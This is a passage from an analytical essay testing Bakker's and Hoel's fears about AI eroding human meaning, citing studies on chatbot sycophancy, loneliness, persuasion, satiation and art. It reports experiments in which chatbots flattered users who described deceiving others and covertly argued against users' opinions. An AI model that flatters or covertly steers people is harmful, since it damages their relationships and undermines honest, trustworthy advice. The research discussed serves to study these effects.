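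### Experiments with chatbots

Several experiments bear on whether chatbots weaken people's ties to each other. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the example of the quarrelling sisters. It compared advice from 11 AI models with advice from people and found that the models endorsed what the user had done about 50 per cent more often, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

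The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering chatbot were more convinced afterward that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also thought its answers were better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

This is the best support for Bakker's account. Approval from a chatbot, which had no stake in the quarrel, made people less willing to make up with the person who did. The experiments also show why companies might keep selling flattery, since their customers like it. But they measured what people intended to do after reading a chatbot's replies or talking to one, and many people who feel wronged apologise a few days later.

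The evidence on loneliness is harder to interpret. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial that researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran with 981 people. They assigned each person to a text chatbot or one of two voice chatbots, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end, depended on it more and spent less time with other people. However, participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether having one makes people lonelier than having none.

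AI is now clearly very good at persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), found in experiments with nearly 77,000 people that the models persuaded mostly by packing their arguments with factual claims. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. Tailoring the message to the individual made little difference, which suggests that AI doesn't rely on finding each person's hidden triggers, the method Bakker would expect it to use.

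*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tests Bakker's fear of unnoticed influence more directly. In an experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved their opinions by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade users moved opinions by 21 points.

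This is strong evidence against the claim that the influence people don't notice is the great danger. It doesn't rule the claim out, because the chatbot argued about only one policy, and only when the topic arose. A companion that a user loved might have more influence, particularly if it were designed to sell something rather than change a political opinion. The result is still worrying, because if people change their minds this much when they know a machine is trying to persuade them, a label saying so won't protect them. But they are responding to arguments, good or bad, while Bakker's theory is about reflexes.

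### Replacing a cue that has failed

The main reply to Bakker is that when a cue stops working, people can stop using it and check some other way. His frogs could never learn to tell hooks from flies, but employers with a similar problem learned quickly.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied job applications on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short contracts. A carefully tailored application used to be a sign of a good worker because it took effort to write. Before AI could write such applications, employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent one. They stopped paying more once AI had made the cue worthless.

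Employers may not have found an equally good replacement for written applications. Galdin and Silbert built a model of this market and simulated what would happen if written applications revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Real employers can set a short paid test instead of reading letters, but a test costs money, and until employers adopt one, good workers lose jobs they would have won.

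The response to Mythos was also a slow repair. By late May 2026, according to the update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. In open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws and the maintainers had fixed 75. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. The standard 90 days for fixing such flaws had not yet run out, so the number fixed was bound to rise, but people were finding flaws faster than they could fix them.

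The same update includes a case much closer to Bakker's subject. A criminal took over the email account of a bank's customer, made fake phone calls and tried to have the bank transfer $1.5 million. Bakker expects cues like a familiar address and a voice on the phone to fail. The bank didn't need to trust the voice to protect its customer, because it had another check, Mythos itself, which stopped the payment. But Anthropic is describing its own product, and we can't tell from one success how many frauds got through.

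Banks and employers find out when they have been wrong, which private people often don't. A bad hire does bad work, and a fraudulent transfer leaves money missing. Someone whose chatbot has wrongly taken her side against her sister may never learn that it was wrong. She feels better, and in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people in her position trusted the flattering chatbot more. None of these studies shows people learning to discount a chatbot's sympathy the way employers learned to discount cover letters.

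She can still check the old way, by going to see her sister. In person, the voice and the face still belong to someone who has something to lose. As long as that is true, false cues can ruin much of what people do through screens without destroying their ability to understand each other. Bakker would answer that this ability needs practice. He argues in "Artificial Meaning" that adolescents learn to read people through painful social failures, and that children who grow up with endlessly agreeable machines will miss those lessons and find real people intolerable. His worry is plausible, but testing it would require a study that follows children, rather than adult volunteers, for years.

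## Hoel's argument that mass imitation drains meaning from art

Hoel's prediction is about what people feel for poems, music and films, so it could come true even if everyone could still read each other's faces. He has defended it with two separate arguments. In 2019 he argued that a machine's work has the form of art but no meaning behind it. In 2025 he argued that once enough machine-made imitations circulate, the human originals begin to feel empty too.

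Machine poems could mean nothing without making Shakespeare's any less moving. A flood of imitations could spoil people's taste for the originals even if human hack writers had made them all and meant every word.

### A love poem without a lover

Hoel's 2019 essay in The Intrinsic Perspective grew out of *Transformer Poetry*, a collection for which Kane Hsieh gave GPT-2 the opening lines of famous poems and published what it added. Given the first four lines of Shakespeare's Sonnet 18, which compares a lover to a summer's day, GPT-2 wrote about fruit trees, rain and fog, did not keep Shakespeare's metre, and ended with "Thou hast not a thousand days to tell me thou art beautiful."

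Hoel thought the poem was nothing special, but the last line moved him because it suggested how fragile love is. The line also appalled him, since GPT-2 had never loved anyone or lived through a day. It had learned which words tend to occur together, and Hoel argued that it was not referring to anything when it used them.

He makes the same argument about music. A model trained on Hildegard von Bingen's liturgies could compose others that she might have written, and they might sound exactly right. But they would lack the longing he hears in hers, so he calls them a "deep fake" of meaning.

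His best example comes from a 1960s essay in which Joan Didion describes how someone at a hippie commune worked out the numerology of her name and found a "double death symbol" in it. Almost forty years later her husband died, and her daughter died soon after. The detail is chilling because Didion wrote it down before either death. If a novelist had invented the same scene, it would be ordinary foreshadowing. Hoel is right that the origin of a text can change what it means to a reader even when the words stay the same. He thinks this is why novelists such as Karl Ove Knausgaard have turned to writing about their own lives.

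Much of the art Hoel loves isn't tied to real events in this way, though. *My Neighbor Totoro*, the Studio Ghibli film he writes about most warmly, is about a forest spirit, but its maker meant something by it. GPT-2's line has no such maker. It still has meaning, because a word like "days" means the same thing whoever or whatever produces it, which is how Hoel could understand the line and be moved by it.

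The essay is also inconsistent about whether audiences care who made a work. Hoel notes that people still watch chess, although a phone can beat the world's best player, because they want to see which human wins. He thinks that with art, people want the song or the painting itself, so he doubts that a "certified human" sticker would matter much. But the Didion example works only on readers who care a great deal about who wrote the words and whether they are true. Perhaps people care about this in a memoir but not in a pop song. If so, the argument applies to much less than art as a whole. Elton (2025), a cultural researcher writing in the magazine UnHerd, cites a blind study in which most people preferred AI imitations of great poets to the poets' own work. Those readers evidently couldn't tell from the words that no poet had written them, but the study doesn't show how they would have felt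 if they had known.

In 2019 Hoel expected machines to take longer to imitate novels than poems, because the models of the time could not keep characters consistent. That described GPT-2 fairly but no longer applies to current models. His argument never depended on this limitation, since even a flawless machine-written novel would have no more experience behind it than the line about the thousand days.

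Even if Hoel is right about all of this, the real Hildegard loses nothing. His conclusion that meaning is draining out of art holds only if the imitations affect the audience. In the 2019 essay, he only hints at how they might, by asking the reader to imagine a website that produces a new and perfect Shakespeare sonnet at every click, and the dread of clicking again and again.

### Ghiblification

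In March 2025, something like that website appeared for pictures. Grant Slatton, a little-known technology entrepreneur, used OpenAI's new image generator to redraw a family photograph in the style of Studio Ghibli. According to Elton, Slatton's post got more than 43 million views in a couple of days. Other people did the same with their own photographs, memes and scenes from television, and the craze became known as Ghiblification.

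Hoel joined in by having the generator redraw a photograph of his children reading together. He was delighted with the result, but by the third picture he felt sad. In his 2025 essay for The Intrinsic Perspective, he set a crowd scene that had taken a Ghibli artist 15 months beside a version he had made with a 30-second prompt. He granted that his crowd all moved in one direction and had none of the original's chaos. One reader objected that the comparison was unfair because the artist had animated a crowd of distinct people, while Hoel had produced a single still. The reader was right, but Hoel's argument doesn't require the copies to be good. He thinks they only need to be close enough to the originals and produced in large numbers.

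Critics of the craze, including Hoel, cited a 2016 documentary in which Hayao Miyazaki, a founder of the studio, called a piece of computer animation "an insult to life itself". A reader commenting on The Intrinsic Perspective pointed out that Miyazaki was watching a demonstration of computer-generated creatures that dragged themselves along by their heads, and that he objected because they seemed to mock people with disabilities. The clip is poor evidence of his views on image generators, which came years later.

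Hoel's second argument rests on *semantic satiation*, the brief loss of a word's felt meaning after someone repeats it many times. He asks his readers to repeat "Ghibli" until only the sounds are left. He argues that imitation is a kind of repetition and need not be exact to have this effect. When a whole culture repeats a style, people stop responding to what the style used to convey and notice only its surface. He expected to feel this himself when he next watched *Totoro* with his children.

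Hoel wrote two days after the generator came out, and his evidence was his own sadness and some posts by people who felt the same. His children provide a counterexample. They pick *Totoro* every weekend, know its scenes by heart, and still jump up and down on the couch when the music starts. Repeated viewing has evidently not drained the film of meaning for them, so Hoel has to claim that imitations can drain it even though weekly viewings of the original have not.

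He also still held his older argument. When a reader pointed out that Bakker had coined "semantic apocalypse", someone who was evidently Hoel replied that his own concern was the lack of conscious intention behind what language models write. He added that he might disagree with Bakker, because neuroscience has had almost no effect on meaning so far.

### What repetition does to a word

Psychologists have studied semantic satiation for more than a century, so we can check how far the analogy holds. In *Testing an associative account of semantic satiation*, Tian and Huber (2010) asked whether the word, its meaning, or the link between them wears out.

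Tian and Huber had volunteers make quick decisions about pairs of words. In the first experiment, the same category name was repeated, as in FRUIT and then APPLE, and the volunteers had to decide whether the second word belonged to the category. The repetition made them faster at first, but after about seven repetitions they were slower than with new categories. In another experiment, the category stayed the same but the words changed each time, as in PEAR and then APPLE, and the volunteers did not slow down. They also did not slow down when one word was repeated and they only had to say whether the next word was identical, which they could do without thinking about its meaning. Tian and Huber concluded that repetition leaves the word and its meaning intact but weakens the link between them.

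If art works the same way, *Totoro* still has its meaning, and only one way of reaching it has weakened. Someone tired of the drawing style could still reach that meaning through the film's music, its story about two siblings, or the memory of watching it as a child.

The experiment with changing words is a bigger problem for Hoel. People who scrolled through Ghibli pictures saw thousands of different ones, much as the volunteers saw one fruit after another without slowing down. Hoel could answer that the style was the same every time, like the word FRUIT, and some experiments with slightly altered words support him. In *Electrocortical N400 Effects of Semantic Satiation*, Ströberg, Andersen and Wiens (2017) showed 25 people a word either 3 or 30 times and kept switching it between capitals, lowercase, bold and italics. They measured a brain response that is normally stronger when the next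 word is unrelated in meaning. After 30 repetitions, the difference in this response between related and unrelated words had shrunk, despite the changes in lettering.

Spoken words gave a different result. Başoğlu (2026), in *Semantic satiation and perceiving meanings*, describes a 1997 experiment in which volunteers slowed down after hearing one voice repeat a word but not after hearing several voices say it. Other researchers have objected that the second group may simply have been listening to the voices. On balance, repetition seems to weaken a word's meaning even if the typeface changes, but not a category's meaning if the words change. A new picture in a familiar style could resemble either case, and experiments on words can't settle which.

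The effect is also small and brief. *Verbal satiation of Chinese bisyllabic words* (2012) reports that volunteers answered 9 milliseconds more slowly once a category had come up 11 times. Reaction time doesn't measure how empty the word felt, and Başoğlu criticizes the field in general because it has mostly recorded reaction times and brain activity instead of asking people how the word seemed.

Few researchers have looked at how long satiation lasts. Wetherill (2014), in the undergraduate thesis *Semantic Satiation among Lexically Ambiguous Words*, tested people between about one and a half and six minutes after the repetition and found that the effect had gone. Kuhl and Anderson (2011), in *More is not always better*, found a lasting effect. Their volunteers said words such as "sheep" aloud for up to 40 seconds and later took a word-association test. Five or ten seconds of repetition made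 "sheep", or the related word "wool", more likely to come to mind. After 40 seconds of repetition, the words were no more or less likely to come to mind than words the volunteers hadn't repeated, and this was still true when the test came about a quarter of an hour later.

Hoel needs an effect that lasts for years. Satiation seems to require repetition packed into a minute or so, and people don't encounter even a very popular style that way. Parents say their children's names many times a day for years without the names losing their meaning, so a constant supply of imitations probably wouldn't deprive people of the few minutes they need to recover. Hoel also mentions a shift of attention from what a word means to how it looks and sounds. This part of his analogy is more promising, because a way of looking at pictures could become a habit and outlast any tiredness. None of these experiments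 followed people for long enough to test this.

### Repeated exposure to paintings

Experiments with paintings are closer to Hoel's subject. In 2003 the psychologist James Cutting briefly showed his students some lesser-known Impressionist works during a course and found that they came to like the ones they had seen more often. This suggested that familiarity alone might explain much of people's taste, including their taste for the classics.

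Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) suspected that Cutting got this result because all his paintings were good. They repeated the experiment with landscapes by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais and by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter whose work critics despise as kitsch. More than a hundred students took part. During classes, some of them saw certain paintings once and other paintings four or five times, and later they rated how much they liked each one. The University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* reports that with more exposure, the students liked Kinkade's paintings less and Millais's more.

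This is awkward for Hoel, who predicts that repetition will wear out good art along with bad. It also suggests, more hopefully, that people may tire of the imitations and still love the originals. One reader of Hoel's essay reported that making a lot of AI pictures had taught them to see what the pictures lacked, and that they now admired real artists far more. Another cited Edison's demonstrations of 1915 to 1925, in which audiences apparently couldn't tell a phonograph from the singer standing beside it. Listeners today wouldn't make that mistake, because they have learned what recordings of that period leave out.

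But one despised painter is a weak basis for a rule about bad art, and the team's plans for a follow-up show how hard such a rule is to test. They considered using paintings by Armen Eloyan, whose work some critics had called crude, but began to like the pictures after looking at them for a while. They then dropped him, reasoning that they would have come to like the paintings less if the work were really bad. If researchers choose bad paintings this way, their results can't disprove the theory that people come to like bad paintings less.

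Cutting and Meskin's team also showed people the same paintings a few times each. Neither measured how people respond to an original after seeing a great many imitations of it, which is the effect Hoel claims. An experiment could test this fairly easily by showing one group several hundred Ghibli-style pictures and another group several hundred unrelated ones. Both groups would then watch *Totoro* and say how much it moved them. The researchers would have to ask again some weeks later to see whether any dulling had lasted, since a brief effect would not amount to a semantic apocalypse.

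Elton doubts that people will tire of the style. He borrows from the Japanese critic Hiroki Azuma, who argued in 2001 that devoted anime fans had stopped caring much about whole stories. Instead, they searched for details that gave them an emotional rush, such as cat ears or a certain hairstyle, wherever these appeared. Elton thinks AI offers everyone this way of consuming culture and that each person will end up in a private world made of favourite fragments. He too expects a loss, but of shared stories rather than, as Hoel predicts, of pleasure in the style.

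### Ultramarine, Caruso and photography

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote the best-known reply to Hoel, "The Colors of Her Coat", published on Astral Codex Ten in 2025. Alexander accepts that people feel the loss Hoel describes but thinks it has happened many times before.

His main example is ultramarine. Medieval painters made this blue from lapis lazuli, a stone that came only from mines in Afghanistan, and it cost so much that they reserved it for the Virgin Mary's robe. A peasant might see a perfect blue only in church, and be awed by it. In the nineteenth century a chemist learned to make the pigment artificially. By the 1960s the French artist Yves Klein could cover whole canvases in a similar blue, and Alexander admits that he would frown at one and walk on. Recordings similarly made the singing of Enrico Caruso commonplace, though people had once crossed Europe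 to hear him. Photographs replaced paintings as the way to see what Paris looked like.

These cases differ from Ghiblification because they made the real thing plentiful, whereas Hoel is worried about imitations. Caruso on a record is still Caruso, and artificial ultramarine is still blue. Some of his readers offered closer precedents. One argued that writers have been copying Tolkien, Wordsworth and the Sherlock Holmes stories for generations, and the originals are as good as ever. Another replied that nobody has ever had to read thousands of versions of *The Lord of the Rings* in a few days. That difference is real, but it matters only if speed causes the damage.

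Alexander says it would be "facile" to stop worrying about this loss because others came before it, and he thinks some of those earlier losses were truly bad. He partly blames them for modern art and architecture, which he dislikes. He also believes he has lost something deep by being unable to marvel at Caruso, but he can't wish that nobody had invented the phonograph.

Hoel looks for a justification for this loss and finds none that satisfies him. Having more music might make up for feeling less about each piece, but he wouldn't trade one great love for a thousand pleasant one-night stands. Or perhaps each art that becomes abundant makes room for a new one, as mass-produced images made Studio Ghibli possible. But if AI becomes better than every human artist and a data centre can run 100,000 copies of it at once, he sees no reason for anything to be scarce again. This is a large concession,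 because the old pattern of loss and renewal could then end with AI. The most he offers in return is that people now get their sense of wonder from living through history, for instance from talking to an AI for the first time.

Alexander is more confident in his advice to individuals. The writer G. K. Chesterton claimed that to someone who really paid attention, the thousandth sunset would be as beautiful as the first. Alexander came to think that Chesterton was simply describing his own experience. He points out that small children will happily hear the same book a thousand times. A viewer who has grown tired of *Totoro* can learn to look at it properly again. He jokingly calls the inability to do so a "skill issue", but adds that this is no answer for a whole society, since some people won't have the skill.

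The laboratory work gives this advice modest support. If repetition weakens only the link to a meaning, and the link recovers within minutes, the meaning should still be there for attention to recover. But attention can't give a machine's poem an author, and it can't help if people stop making the films. One of Hoel's readers worried that they would stop, and gave portrait painting as an example. After photography, few people sat for portraits, so fewer painters learned the trade, and this reader thinks even the best of them are now worse than the old masters. Animation could decline in the same way if beginners can no longer earn a living from ordinary work while they learn. This would do lasting harm to art even if audiences felt the same as before, and it seems a better-founded worry than satiation.

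Hoel's prediction depends on how good AI becomes. In the comments on The Intrinsic Perspective, he wrote that if progress slowed, AI would remain a tool and culture could probably survive it. His nightmare was a machine that could produce a complete Ghibli film at the click of a button. He expected human art to survive only in small niches after that. He compared this to the printing press, which let people read the Bible for themselves and, he argued, helped to disenchant them with Catholicism. A reader replied that Catholicism still exists and people are still building cathedrals.

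In March 2025 Hoel said cultural draining was what he feared most from AI in the near future. He was less concerned about superintelligence, since AI then couldn't finish a Pokémon game that many children beat at ten. By September 2026 he was calling for a ban on "smart machines making smarter machines".
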